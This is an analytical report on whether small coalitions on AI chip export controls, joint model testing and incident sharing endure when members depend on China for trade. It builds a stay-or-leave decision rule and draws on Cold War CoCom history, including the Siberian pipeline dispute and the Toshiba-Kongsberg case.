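# How long small coalitions on AI safety last when their members depend economically on a rival

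## What the coalitions promise and how their members depend on a rival

Advanced AI models need large numbers of specialised chips, and a handful of countries make those chips and the machines that produce them. Since 2022 the United States has been drawing these countries into small groups that withhold the best chips and machines from China. Other groups of governments, with some of the same members, have promised to test AI models together and to tell one another when an AI system causes harm. Nearly all the members trade heavily with China, selling goods there, buying materials that Chinese plants refine, or both. Once Chinese officials start holding up shipments, a government may be less willing to keep a promise that was easy for its predecessor to make.

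A coalition's lead state is the one that organises it and can reward or punish the other members. This is usually the United States. The rival is the outside state whose access the controls restrict, which is China today and was the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

### What counts as a minilateral coalition

The political scientist Miles Kahler coined the word "minilateralism" in 1992 (Patrick, 2015, *The New "New Multilateralism"*). The journalist Moisés Naím popularized it in 2009, when he urged governments to stop seeking agreement among nearly 200 states and to gather only the few that could make the most difference to a given problem. Scholars have not settled how few that should be. *Indo-Pacific Minilateralism and Strategic Competition (I)* (Wilkins, Hirono and colleagues, 2024) gives two definitions. One allows three to nine countries, while the other specifies usually three or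 four, working on a specific threat for a limited time.

Here, a minilateral coalition is a small group of states, chosen for what they can contribute, that coordinates policy outside a universal body. This definition draws on Tirkey (2021), who stresses in *Minilateralism* the "critical mass" of states that a particular purpose requires. The Netherlands, for example, is invited because a Dutch company makes the most advanced chip-printing machines in the world. How members are chosen is a better test than how many there are, since some of the coalitions discussed here grew fairly large. The Cold War export control committee reached 17 members, and Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on AI supply chains, had 26 signatories by November 2026, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

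An alliance such as NATO rests on a treaty in which members promise to defend one another. A treaty organisation such as the World Trade Organization has a charter, a staff, binding rules and a procedure for disputes. A universal body such as the United Nations is open to every state, including the rival. Minilateral coalitions usually have none of these features. Wilkins and colleagues count the absence of a treaty or charter as an advantage, since each member can adjust how far it takes part without giving up cooperation with outsiders. They also note that the strongest member may dominate the agenda when no formal structure restrains it. A state with large economic interests in China can probably join only because the arrangement is so loose, and that looseness also makes it easy to leave.

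### The three commitments

Export controls on compute (processing power) are the costly commitment. A member that imposes them requires its firms to obtain a licence before they sell advanced AI chips, or the machines for making them, to the rival, and it refuses most applications. The member gives up revenue, some of which would have funded its firms' next generation of products, and it risks retaliation. Another supplier may also sell the rival what the member has stopped selling, which is known as backfilling, and the member then loses the revenue without restricting the rival's compute.

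Other governments can detect much of the cheating. Lithography machines are the size of a bus, few exist, and each needs regular servicing, so customs statistics and company accounts show roughly where they go. Chips are harder to track because smugglers can route them through third countries. A ministry that quietly grants too many licences is even harder to catch, at least until the sales appear in a company's annual report.

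In joint testing, several governments' institutes evaluate the same AI model with agreed methods. A member gives up staff time and some freedom to choose its own tests, and it may have to show partners techniques it would rather keep secret, but it doesn't give up any trade with China. Everyone notices if an institute stays away, but if it takes part and holds back its best methods, only the other participants could suspect it, and they may not be able to prove it.

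An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, nearly causes it, or acts outside its authorisation. A government that shares incidents gives its partners information that can embarrass its own companies or expose a weakness before anyone has fixed it. A government can cheat by not reporting an incident, and its partners will never find out unless a victim, a journalist or an employee speaks up. Incident sharing costs far less in lost trade than export control, but it is much harder to check.

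### Whether export controls are a safety measure

Everyone counts joint testing and incident sharing as safety measures, but people disagree about whether export controls are one, and that disagreement affects how long the controls are likely to last.

The safety case for chip controls has two parts. First, training a leading model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips or more, so a state that cannot buy them will reach dangerous capabilities later, and governments can use the delay to learn how to test and secure such systems. Second, chips are easier to control than software, which anyone can copy easily, because they are physical objects made in very few factories. Governments that monitor chip sales know roughly who can train large models and can attach conditions to the sales. On this view, the controls make AI governable, and China is only the first state they apply to.

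Sceptics see US export controls on chips as plain competition. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the country should keep as large a lead as it could in technologies such as advanced chips. A lead makes nobody safer unless the leader uses it to improve safety, which the controls don't require. In August 2025 Washington let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H20 chip in China in return for 15% of the proceeds. That bargain is hard to reconcile with a belief that the chip was dangerous in Chinese hands. The controls may also drive Chinese firms to build their own suppliers, in which case they would delay China less and give Washington less leverage over time.

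These readings are partly compatible, since a state can slow a rival for selfish reasons and still give everyone more time. But they differ on what would justify lifting the controls. Someone who holds the safety view should be willing to trade them for a verified agreement with China on how both sides develop AI, while someone who wants the lead for its own sake would refuse. Within a coalition, a government that accepts the safety case has its own reason to keep a control in place, whereas one that sees only American commercial advantage will likely keep it only as long as Washington makes leaving expensive.

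### Who holds which step of the chip supply chain

American firms dominate design, the first step in making an AI chip. Nvidia and AMD design most of the AI chips that the world's data centres buy, using design software that also comes mainly from American companies.

Lithography machines print circuits by projecting patterned light onto a silicon wafer. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). The next most advanced kind, immersion DUV, sends deep ultraviolet light through a film of water to sharpen the image. ASML leads in these machines too, and the Japanese firm Nikon is a distant second. A chipmaker without EUV can still produce fairly advanced chips by using DUV machines to expose the same layer several times, though this costs more and causes more defects. The older machines therefore matter a great deal to export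 control. American and Japanese firms make most of the tools that deposit, etch, clean and inspect the layers of a chip, and Japan also supplies many of the specialised chemicals.

South Korea leads in the fast memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. TSMC manufactures most of the processors themselves at its plants in Taiwan.

All of this depends on refined minerals, where the rival has the advantage. In *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2025*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) examined 20 minerals with strategic uses and found that China was the largest refiner of 19, with an average market share of about 70%. (The 2026 edition gives 72% for 2025, but that is the average share of the top refining country for each mineral, counting Indonesia for nickel and excluding rare earths.) Chips need small amounts of several of these minerals, including gallium, a by-product of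 aluminium and zinc production. The IEA puts China's share of gallium refining above 90%. In December 2024, Beijing restricted exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

The dependence is partly mutual. Liu (2026) notes in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that China produces the most raw silicon but relies on Germany and South Korea for about 69% of its purified silicon.

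The United States does not hold most of these steps, but nearly every advanced chip factory contains American machines and software. A state ordinarily licenses goods that leave its own territory, but the foreign direct product rule lets the United States also require licences for some goods that foreign firms make abroad. Such a good needs an American licence if it is bound for a buyer, country or use that the rule covers, and if specified American technology or software was used to make it or the equipment in the plant that made it. When Washington applied the rule to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders, although the chips would have gone from Taiwan to China without passing through the United States.

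The lead state can use the rule as a partial substitute for a coalition and as a threat against partners within one. If a partner declines to adopt controls, American controls may still bind its firms. Mayer and Afterman observed in *Do more clubbing* that the Biden administration turned to this kind of extraterritorial law when allies showed little enthusiasm for its restrictions on China.

Beijing has since written a rule of the same type. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence for products made outside China if certain Chinese materials made up more than 0.1% of the products' value, or if their makers had used Chinese rare earth technology (IEA, *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality*, 2025). Beijing then suspended the rule until November 2026. A firm in a coalition state could in principle need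 permission from both capitals for a single sale.

### Selling to the rival and buying from it

Market dependence is reliance on the rival as a buyer, as when ASML sells lithography machines to Chinese chipmakers. A firm that loses such a market suffers over quarters and years, during which it still has cash and existing orders and can look for other customers. Its government will hear the firm's complaints well before anyone loses a job.

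Input dependence is reliance on the rival for materials or parts that are hard to replace, and export controls can disrupt their supply within weeks. On 4 April 2025 China introduced export controls on seven heavy rare earth elements and on the magnets that contain them, which are used in electric motors of every size. Exports fell sharply in April and May, and the IEA reports that some carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere cut production or temporarily shut factories.

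Carmakers were affected so quickly because they could not buy the magnets at any price without a licence from Beijing, and a car cannot leave the factory with a motor missing. They could easily have paid more. The IEA estimates that rare earths make up less than 1% of a vehicle's value, and that a tripling of their price would add 0.1% to the cost of a car. Carmakers also had few other suppliers, since China made 94% of the world's magnets of this type and new rare earth mines elsewhere take around eight years to open. Many magnet makers tried to replace the restricted elements with holmium, but in October Beijing announced controls on holmium as well.

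The IEA estimates that the October 2025 controls, if Beijing enforced them in full, would put $6.5 trillion of yearly production outside China at risk. That figure measures exposure, and actual losses would depend on how many licences Beijing granted and how long the shortage lasted.

States that restrict exports gradually lose leverage as buyers develop other sources. Liu gives the example of Japan, which restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019 and prompted South Korea to build up its own producers. *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (IEA, 2026) reports that China's share of rare earth refining fell from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, and projects 70% by 2035 if planned plants open on time. (Another part of the agency's 2026 analysis still puts the share above 90%.) Stockpiles would help sooner. The IEA estimates that stockpiling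 11 high-risk materials would have a net cost of under $900 million a year for all countries outside the dominant supplier, far less than a stoppage could cost. Without stockpiles, a government would face shortages within weeks but wait several years for new sources of supply, and it may well lose an election in the meantime.

Economic coercion means cutting trade, or threatening to cut it, to make a state change its policy. Both kinds of dependence make it possible, and the lead state is also vulnerable. In July 2025 the United States lifted its licence requirements for selling chip design software to China after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms.

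Smaller members have less to bargain with. Wilkins and colleagues describe a "security/economic disconnect" in Australia and Japan, which rely on the United States for defence but have become more closely tied to China in trade. States in this position often hedge, which means they keep working ties with both the lead state and the rival so as not to depend on either alone. Mayer and Afterman write that the Philippines, Singapore, Vietnam and the United Kingdom drew closer to Washington on defence while maintaining or expanding economic cooperation with Beijing. A hedging state can be a sincere member of a coalition, but it will prefer commitments to which China has little objection.

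### Four signs that a commitment has lasted

A commitment is durable if it still governs what members do after governments change or costs rise. Regular meetings are weak evidence of this. For years, members of the G20, the forum of the largest economies, have submitted their economic plans to one another for review, but Tirkey finds it unclear whether this ever changed any member's policy. Judging the cases therefore requires a stricter standard, with four signs: membership, legal force, actual behaviour, and whether the commitments grow stronger or weaker.

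Membership is the easiest feature of a coalition to observe. The first version of the Quad, a security dialogue between the United States, Japan, Australia and India, failed after Japan's prime minister Shinzo Abe resigned in 2007 and Australia elected Kevin Rudd, who withdrew. Growth in membership is harder to interpret, because a group can recruit by asking less of newcomers. Patrick describes how the United States guarded against this in the Proliferation Security Initiative, a coalition formed in 2003 to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction. Other countries could join only if they endorsed the founders' norms and priorities, which made the coalition more likely to keep its original purpose as it grew.

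A promise's legal force depends on whether the member has written it into national law, with penalties for firms that break it. A licensing regulation stays in force until a minister repeals it, whereas a new government can let a joint declaration lapse by doing nothing. But officials can approve every application under a strict law, so assessing a promise also requires evidence of behaviour, such as licences refused, machines shipped, test results published and incidents reported. A state that refuses to sell goods the rival no longer wants loses no sales by keeping its promise, so its compliance is little evidence of what it would do under pressure.

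It takes several years to see whether commitments are strengthening or weakening. Chip technology moves quickly and sellers adapt to the rules, as Nvidia did when it designed chips for Chinese customers that fell just below the American performance limits. If members do not revise their control lists, the commitment weakens with every product cycle, even though no government has left and no law has changed.

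## Why a member stays or leaves

A government that restricts chip exports to China can usually lift the restriction when it likes. Whether it does depends on what it gains and loses from the restriction, and on how other governments would respond if it stopped. A simple rule can combine these factors.

### A decision rule with six terms

The terms are:

- b, the security value that the government sees in keeping its own control
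- s, compensation from partners, such as subsidies or lower tariffs
- λ (lambda), the penalty it expects from the lead state if it leaves
- m, what its firms lose by not selling to the rival
- p, the probability that the rival retaliates
- r, what the retaliation would cost

A government that keeps the control gets b + s, and it pays m plus the expected cost of retaliation, p·r. A government that leaves gets its sales back and avoids the retaliation, but it forgoes b and s and suffers λ. Keeping the control is therefore worth b + s − m − p·r, while leaving is worth −λ, so the government keeps the control when

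b + s + λ ≥ m + p·r

The first term, b, counts only the difference that a member's own control makes, because the member benefits from its partners' controls whether or not it keeps its own. That difference is large for the Netherlands, home of the only company that makes EUV machines. But if a country has one of the five firms that supply an etching chemical, and the other four still sell to China, b may be close to zero, however much the country's government fears China.

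Suppose, using invented numbers, that b = 4, s = 1, λ = 2, m = 3, p = 0.4 and r = 5, all in the same units. The left side of the rule is 7 and the right side is 5, so the member stays. Then an election brings in a government that worries less about Chinese AI, which lowers b from 4 to 1.5. The left side falls to 4.5 and the member leaves, although its firms, its partners and China have done nothing new.

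Now suppose the partners promise to cover 60% of the cost of any retaliation. The member's own share of r falls from 5 to 2, the right side falls to 3.8, and the same government stays. Covering 25% would have been just enough. An extra 0.5 of ordinary compensation would also have kept the government in the coalition, but the partners would pay that every year, whereas they pay for retaliation only if it happens.

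The effect of a threat also depends heavily on who is in office. By the same numbers, the first government would stay until the probability of retaliation passed 0.8, but its successor would leave at anything above 0.3. A rival whose threat fails against one government may therefore succeed with the same threat after a change of government.

### What the rival can take away

The idea behind p·r goes back to the economist Albert Hirschman, whose book *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) explained how a government could use trade to dominate other countries, as Nazi Germany had done with its smaller neighbours to the east. Any government can stop trade across its own borders, so a trading partner that would suffer badly from a stoppage has a reason to keep that government content. The harm depends on how much the partner gains from the trade and how easily it could find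 other buyers or suppliers. A large state can therefore gain power over a small one by offering it good terms, because the small state then has more to lose. *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman's later critical notes on the book, returns to these unequal relationships and how governments can manipulate them.

The economists David Yang of Harvard and Ernest Liu of Princeton used modern trade data to test Hirschman's predictions, measuring how much pressure each country could apply by threatening to disrupt trade. According to the Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), they find that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. So if both powers could threaten only ordinary trade, r would outweigh λ for many coalition members.

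A member can influence p. Robert Rogowsky, a former chief economist of the US International Trade Commission, describes in *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge* (2026) how Japan presented its 2023 controls on chipmaking tools as a neutral safeguard against misuse and let Washington take the lead in public. Beijing knew the controls affected China, but it had less of an insult to respond to.

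### What the lead state can take away

λ can be large even for a state that trades little with the United States. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explain why. Firms save money by using the same intermediary as everyone else, so economic networks tend to develop a few hubs that are very hard to avoid. A government with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which the two political scientists call the panopticon effect, or shut others out of it, the chokepoint effect. They distinguish this power from that of a large home market, and also from the hold that a supplier has over a single dependent customer, which was Hirschman's subject.

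A government needs both a hub on its territory and an institution that can give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman compare SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international transfers, with the internet. In finance, the US government had a Treasury office with strong legal powers, and with its allies' agreement it could both monitor the traffic and cut countries off. American companies dominated the internet, and the US government collected a great deal of intelligence from them, but it had no comparable means of making them exclude foreigners. The European Union had leverage over SWIFT but could rarely use it, because its members first had to agree unanimously on sanctions.

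Chips look more like finance. Chipmaking depends on American design software and machine parts, and the foreign direct product rule lets the Commerce Department cut foreign firms off from them. A Dutch or Taiwanese company that lost access to this technology could not simply buy it elsewhere, so λ can be high even for a country that sells most of its exports to China. China's hold on rare earth refining is also a chokepoint. No government has comparable power over oil because, as Farrell and Newman point out, oil has too many sellers for anyone to control the market from a single point.

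Threats of this kind can work without being carried out. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that a government that would rather concede than suffer sanctions will concede before they start, so most successful coercion should end at the threat stage. The public record therefore understates λ. It also understates Chinese pressure, because a government that never adopted a control for fear of Beijing leaves no broken commitment to record.

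### Friends and foes

The rule gives one unit of λ the same weight as one unit of p·r. But Drezner (1999), in *The Sanctions Paradox*, gives a reason to expect pressure from an ally to achieve more than equal pressure from an adversary. He begins with two cases. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, United Nations sanctions cost it about half its pre-war national product, yet it gave up no Kuwaiti territory until an American-led coalition drove it out by force. In 1991 the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel, a much smaller loss, to make it freeze new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused and lost the June 1992 election, which officials in both countries attributed to his refusal. His successor, Yitzhak Rabin, agreed to the freeze.

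Drezner attributes this to states looking ahead to the next dispute. A state that gives in to an adversary loses the current dispute and strengthens an opponent it expects to face again, which may now see it as an easy target. With an ally, a state worries less about this and more about the immediate costs. The side making the threats reasons the same way. Drezner therefore expects adversaries to sanction each other often, even when it costs the sender nearly as much as the target, and to get little for it. He expects allies to threaten each other rarely, and only when the target has far more to lose, but to win large concessions when they do.

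Two hand-picked cases cannot establish this, and Drezner also runs statistical tests and examines Russia's pressure on 14 other former Soviet republics. If he is right, the rule needs to include an extra loss from giving in to the rival. This loss could be small, since 0.5 would be enough to keep the new government in the coalition in the worked example.

The lead state's advantage is weaker with states that hedge. Malaysia has no strong reason to expect more quarrels with Beijing than with Washington, so it may treat pressure from both in much the same way. The lead state can also lose the advantage by quarrelling with its friends. Rogowsky notes that steep American tariffs have pushed India towards China, although Washington wants India as a partner in technology controls.

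### Why partners believe the lead state

Both λ and s are promises about what the lead state will do later, and they have no effect on a member that doubts them. Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, studied how one state persuades others to join its sanctions. The others would prefer to free ride, benefiting from the sanctions while continuing to trade. The leader therefore uses threats or side payments to link the sanctions to something else they care about.

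Martin argues that partners are more likely to believe these threats and offers when backing down would hurt the leader politically. Political scientists call this harm an audience cost. A leader raises it by adopting sanctions that hurt its own economy or by working through an international institution, because giving up would then make it look foolish or unreliable. Martin tested the argument on 99 cases of economic sanctions since 1945 and found that costly measures by the leader went together with high levels of cooperation. Martin's *Coercive cooperation* adds four detailed case studies, including one on high-technology sanctions against the Soviet Union, and again stresses institutions and the leader's willingness to bear heavy costs.

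The correlation could also arise because some targets frighten everyone. Against such a target, the leader will accept high costs and its partners will cooperate, even if neither is watching the other. In terms of the rule, a high b throughout the coalition could produce the same pattern as a credible λ. Martin also points out that her data contain only sanctions that somebody imposed, so they cannot show how often states waited for a leader and none came forward.

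Still, the history of chip controls fits her argument fairly well. In October 2022 Washington restricted its own firms' sales before any partner had agreed to follow, and the Netherlands and Japan joined the next year. Washington has since made the linkage explicit with some smaller states. In October 2025 Malaysia and Cambodia signed trade agreements with the United States. Rogowsky reports that they promised to align with American export controls and to keep their companies from replacing the restricted American sales. Because access to the American market was at stake, the same agreement could serve as both compensation and a threat.

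### How one member's restraint tempts another

Each supplier that stops selling to China makes the Chinese market more profitable for those that remain. A textbook model gives a rough estimate of how much. Suppose two firms in different countries make the same product at the same unit cost, c, and each chooses how much to sell to Chinese buyers. The price is a − Q, where a is the most that any buyer would pay and Q is the total quantity sold. When both firms sell, each earns a profit of (a − c)²/9. If one stops, the other has a monopoly and earns (a − c)²/4, which is 2.25 times as much.

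In the worked example, this raises m from 3 to 6.75. The right side becomes 8.75 and the left side is 7, so even the original government, which took the danger seriously, would leave. In practice the temptation is usually smaller, at least at first, because factories take time to expand and chip buyers cannot switch suppliers immediately.

But a partner's restraint also raises b, which gives a member more reason to stay. A member's own control hardly slows the rival while another supplier keeps selling, but once that supplier has stopped, the member alone decides whether the rival gets the product. In the example, b would have to rise from 4 to 5.75 to keep the first government in. A government that believes the safety case for the controls might well raise its b that much, but one that doesn't will notice only the extra profit.

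The evidence is mixed on whether wider participation makes sanctions work better. Drezner (2000) reported that repeated statistical tests had found either no link or a negative one between cooperation among the sanctioning states and success. A larger, more recent dataset points the other way. These tests measure whether the target changed its policy, whereas chip controls mainly try to keep a product from the target. A single supplier can defeat that purpose by selling what all the others withhold.

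Close allies feel the temptation too, as happened in the memory chip market. In May 2023 China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from Micron, an American company, apparently in retaliation for American controls. According to Rogowsky, South Korea's government did not stop Samsung and SK Hynix from taking over the orders. This was not strictly backfilling, because China had shut Micron out, but the Korean firms faced the same incentive. The episode also suggests that China can divide a coalition by punishing one member in a way that enriches another. Rogowsky writes that each government has to consider that China may single it out and that its partners may not make up the loss.

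Chinese firms can fill the gap as well. In late 2022, Beijing was reportedly preparing more than 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of support for its chip industry. As Chinese products improve, m falls because foreign firms would lose the orders anyway, but b also falls because the control no longer blocks access to much.

Sales by the lead state do more damage, since they lower b for every member. When Washington let Nvidia sell the H20 in China, it gave AMD's MI308 chip the same terms. A Dutch minister who blocks a lithography sale to slow Chinese AI achieves less if Chinese firms can buy the processors from California. American officials said the H20 was well behind Nvidia's best chips and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. If they are right, b falls only slightly. But on Martin's account, the sales also hurt the lead state's credibility,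 because it no longer bears the cost it wants others to bear. Suppose b halves in the original example, from 4 to 2. Both sides of the rule then equal 5, and the member barely stays. It leaves if it also halves its estimate of λ, from 2 to 1.

### Where the rule misleads

No cabinet works out this sum, and in practice cabinets probably give m more weight than it has in the rule. The trade ministry can estimate m fairly well, because the firms that would lose the sales are happy to supply the figure. Nobody has a comparable estimate of b, and a slower Chinese AI programme would benefit the whole population, most of whom have never thought about it.

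Lobbying can also weaken the lead state's threats. In 1982 the United States tried to stop its allies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. American firms lobbied heavily to soften the sanctions, and members of Congress introduced bills to end the unilateral American measures. Martin takes this as a sign that Congress would not have supported escalating the dispute into a trade war. European governments could read the same bills, and would have been right to lower their estimate of λ.

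The terms also affect one another, so changing one while holding the rest fixed can be a mistake. The rule treats retaliation only as a cost, but retaliation can also persuade a government that its worries were justified. Rogowsky finds that China's 2023 restrictions on gallium and germanium strengthened the view in Washington, Tokyo and some European capitals that dependence on China was a strategic liability. The effect on b may also depend on who is asking. Many European governments dislike being seen to follow Washington's lead, and Germany has wanted controls to include countries such as India so that the controls do not look like rules imposed by a Western bloc.

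Pressure from the lead state can reduce b for a similar reason. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored sanctions that applied even to foreign firms with no presence in America. France's finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet", and European officials began exploring ways to finance trade outside the American financial system. Farrell and Newman expected little practical effect in the short term. They worried that Washington could use up the goodwill of its allies, who had accepted such pressure because they shared American values and gained more than they lost. Raising λ from 2 to 3 achieves nothing if the resentment lowers b by 1. Over a decade the allies may also design American parts out of their products, which would reduce λ as well. Heavy pressure is therefore likely to work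 better in a single crisis than as a permanent way of holding a coalition together.

A more basic difficulty is that b cannot be observed, which makes it easy to explain any outcome afterwards by choosing a suitable value. A fair test of the rule requires estimating the terms before the decision. Company accounts give a range for m, and earlier export restrictions give some idea of r. The best evidence for b is probably what a government did before anyone put pressure on it. If a government keeps a control after its own interest has faded and Washington has stopped insisting, the rule leaves something out. Often this will be inertia, because repealing a regulation takes a minister's time and requires a public explanation.

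## The Cold War export control committee, 1949 to 1994

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, is the longest test of what keeps members in an export control coalition. From January 1950 to March 1994, the United States and its allies used it to keep military and advanced industrial technology from the Soviet Union, its satellites and China. No member left during those 44 years, although members changed governments many times, American aid ended and trade with the East grew.

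### A gentlemen's agreement in Paris

CoCom had no treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment, which did research for the US Congress, doubted in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) that the founders had even written down their understanding. It interviewed officials in several member states, and those from West Germany said CoCom would probably collapse if it became a formal organisation, because the French would refuse to acknowledge it in public and parliaments would have to debate the embargo openly. CoCom began with seven states, eight more had joined by 1953, and Spain and Australia joined later. Their mid-level diplomats and technical specialists met in Paris.

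Members kept three lists of controlled goods. They rarely argued about the munitions list or the atomic energy list. The third list covered industrial goods with possible military uses, such as computers and jet engines, and it caused most of the disputes. Members agreed to sell some of these goods only with permission, others only up to a quota, and the rest only if they monitored how the buyer used them. The lists were officially secret, but anyone could work out most of the industrial list from the published American control list by crossing off the items marked as controlled only by the United States.

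A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item asked its own government for an exception, and the government took the request to the committee's weekly meeting in Paris. Approval had to be unanimous, so any member could block another's sale. A government could still go ahead by invoking its national interest, but a State Department official counted only about 12 such cases in 30 years. More often, a government with an awkward sale avoided the committee and spoke directly to the other member governments, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

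In 1977 members considered 1,087 export requests and refused 31. That is a low rate, although firms had little reason to apply for sales they expected to be refused. The United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases. It also submitted 419 of that year's requests, nearly two-fifths of the total, and took the longest to answer other members' requests. French officials suspected that some members blocked a sale only until their own firms could offer the same product.

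Each government enforced the rules on its own firms under its own laws. A short CIA paper from the early 1980s, *COCOM Book Cable*, suggests that CoCom's greatest weakness was its reliance on exporters to report their own sales truthfully.

### From American aid to a shorter list

In its first years CoCom depended on American aid. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's entire trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. The Battle Act, a 1951 American law, threatened to end aid to any country that sold restricted goods to the Communist bloc. The United States never carried out the threat. The act let the president continue aid in unusual circumstances, and American officials approved allies' requests for exceptions in CoCom partly to give him grounds to do so. The Office of Technology Assessment could not tell whether the threat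 had worked or whether the United States had avoided a quarrel with its allies. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth more than American aid, at roughly $2.5 billion against $2.0 billion.

The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, according to one estimate based on national lists and interviews. After the fighting stopped, European governments pressed for more trade, and members cut the list to 170 items by August 1954 and 118 by July 1958. It then settled at around 150. These counts are rough, since one item could cover a single machine or a whole class of them. According to the CIA paper, Soviet factories also learned to make some of the goods, and more suppliers appeared outside CoCom. In terms of the decision rule, the value of each control (b) was falling while the sales forgone (m) were rising.

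Washington's power to punish its allies also declined, though more slowly for some than for others. In November 1962 it tried to stop them from selling wide steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. It took the proposal to NATO because it knew Britain would not agree in CoCom. West Germany, where the United States had the most leverage, forced its firms to cancel signed contracts. Britain ignored the embargo, and Italy and Japan also kept selling pipe. The embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year and encouraged the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe industry.

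### The Siberian pipeline

A much larger dispute followed in 1981. The Soviet Union planned a 3,000-mile pipeline from Siberia to carry 40 billion cubic metres of gas a year to Western Europe (Hardt and Gold, *Soviet Gas Pipeline*, 1982). West Germany agreed to buy 10.5 billion and France 8 billion. European firms would supply much of the equipment, and Soviet orders for this and other pipelines might reach $10–15 billion in the first half of the 1980s. According to the CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline*, Europeans saw the gas as a fairly cheap substitute for uncertain Middle Eastern oil, and the orders as relief for high unemployment.

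The Reagan administration feared that Moscow could threaten to cut off the gas in a crisis. The European Community (1982) replied that Siberian gas would meet less than 4% of its energy needs even at full flow in 1990. West Germany had also arranged nearly complete backup supplies, although the other buyers had not.

In December 1981 Poland's government imposed martial law. Reagan blamed Moscow and banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The ban threatened the pipeline because the European firms building its compressors relied on rotors designed by General Electric. General Electric lost a licence to export $175 million of rotors and other parts. One French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, could make the rotors under licence, but in June 1982 Reagan banned this too by extending the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American firms and to foreign firms using American technology.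 The foreign direct product rule, which the United States later used against Huawei, works in a similar way, and the more recent MATCH Act takes the same extraterritorial approach to Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines.

European governments responded by ordering their firms to disobey Washington. France told its companies in July to honour their contracts. In August Britain gave four firms the same instruction under a 1980 law against foreign interference in trade. When Dresser France's Texas parent told it to stop work on its compressors, the French government requisitioned the subsidiary's services under a 1959 law. Firms now faced penalties whichever government they obeyed, but they could at least tell Washington that they had no choice.

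Washington soon reduced its penalties. In late August, after a freighter left Le Havre with three compressors, the Commerce Department barred Dresser France and another French firm from receiving any American goods, services or technology. By 1 September the administration was preparing to limit the penalties to oil and gas equipment, and it applied the narrower penalties to Italian, British and West German firms that shipped equipment over the next few weeks. Losing their Soviet contracts would have hurt some of these firms far more than the penalties did. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that the West German parent of one turbine maker might go bankrupt without a Soviet order worth $265 million.

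The allies broke no promise made in CoCom, because they had never agreed there to withhold the compressors. The European Community pointed out that Washington had justified the ban on foreign policy grounds, not national security. The United States was also asking others to bear more of the cost than it bore itself, having resumed large grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (2019) lists a failure to show readiness to absorb costs among the lessons of the episode. Martin's work on sanctions would lead one to expect this weakness.

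Reagan lifted the ban on 13 November 1982. In a radio address published by the Reagan Library (1982), he said the allies had agreed to sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives, to strengthen controls on strategic goods, and to monitor their financial dealings with Moscow. France said it "was not a party to the agreement", according to the New York Times reports summarised in Ultimate70s' *Saturday November 13, 1982* (1982). When reporters asked Reagan whether he had caved in, he denied it.

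He had won some concessions, but the existing pipeline contracts went ahead. The talks probably succeeded because the two sides kept them separate from the ban. At a National Security Council meeting four days earlier, Secretary of State George Shultz explained that the allies had avoided discussing the sanctions and so did not feel they were negotiating under duress, according to minutes held by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation.

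### Milling machines for Leningrad

While the governments were arguing about gas, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, secretly broke a CoCom rule that the Japanese government had accepted. The rule banned sales to the Soviet bloc of milling machines that could cut along more than two axes, because they could make quieter submarine propellers. In April 1981 the company agreed to sell four nine-axis machines to a Soviet trade organisation with KGB connections. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) gives the price as $17.4 million.

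Toshiba Machine told MITI, the Japanese trade ministry, that it was selling a simpler two-axis model for a civilian plant in Leningrad. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls and told its own ministry that they were for less advanced machinery. Both ministries approved the exports. Two years later Toshiba Machine sold four more banned machines disguised as drilling equipment.

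There are two accounts of how the sales were discovered. In one, an employee of the small trading company that had arranged the deal tried to blackmail his colleagues and eventually contacted CoCom. In the other, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and combined this with other evidence. Japanese and Norwegian inspectors did not catch the fraud in either account.

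The affair became public in March 1987 and caused an uproar in Washington, where a member of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio on camera. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ran from $1 billion to $100 billion, a range that mostly reflects how little anyone knew. Congress wanted mandatory trade sanctions. In *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987), which the Office of Management and Budget circulated to other agencies, the State Department argued that such sanctions would weaken allied support for export controls and invite retaliation. The administration preferred smaller penalties, such as refusing to renew a Toshiba subsidiary's distribution licence. In 1988 Congress went further and banned imports of Toshiba Machine's products for three years, except under contracts signed before 30 June 1987, according to a customs ruling reproduced in TariffLens'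 *Toshiba-Kongsberg Sanctions*.

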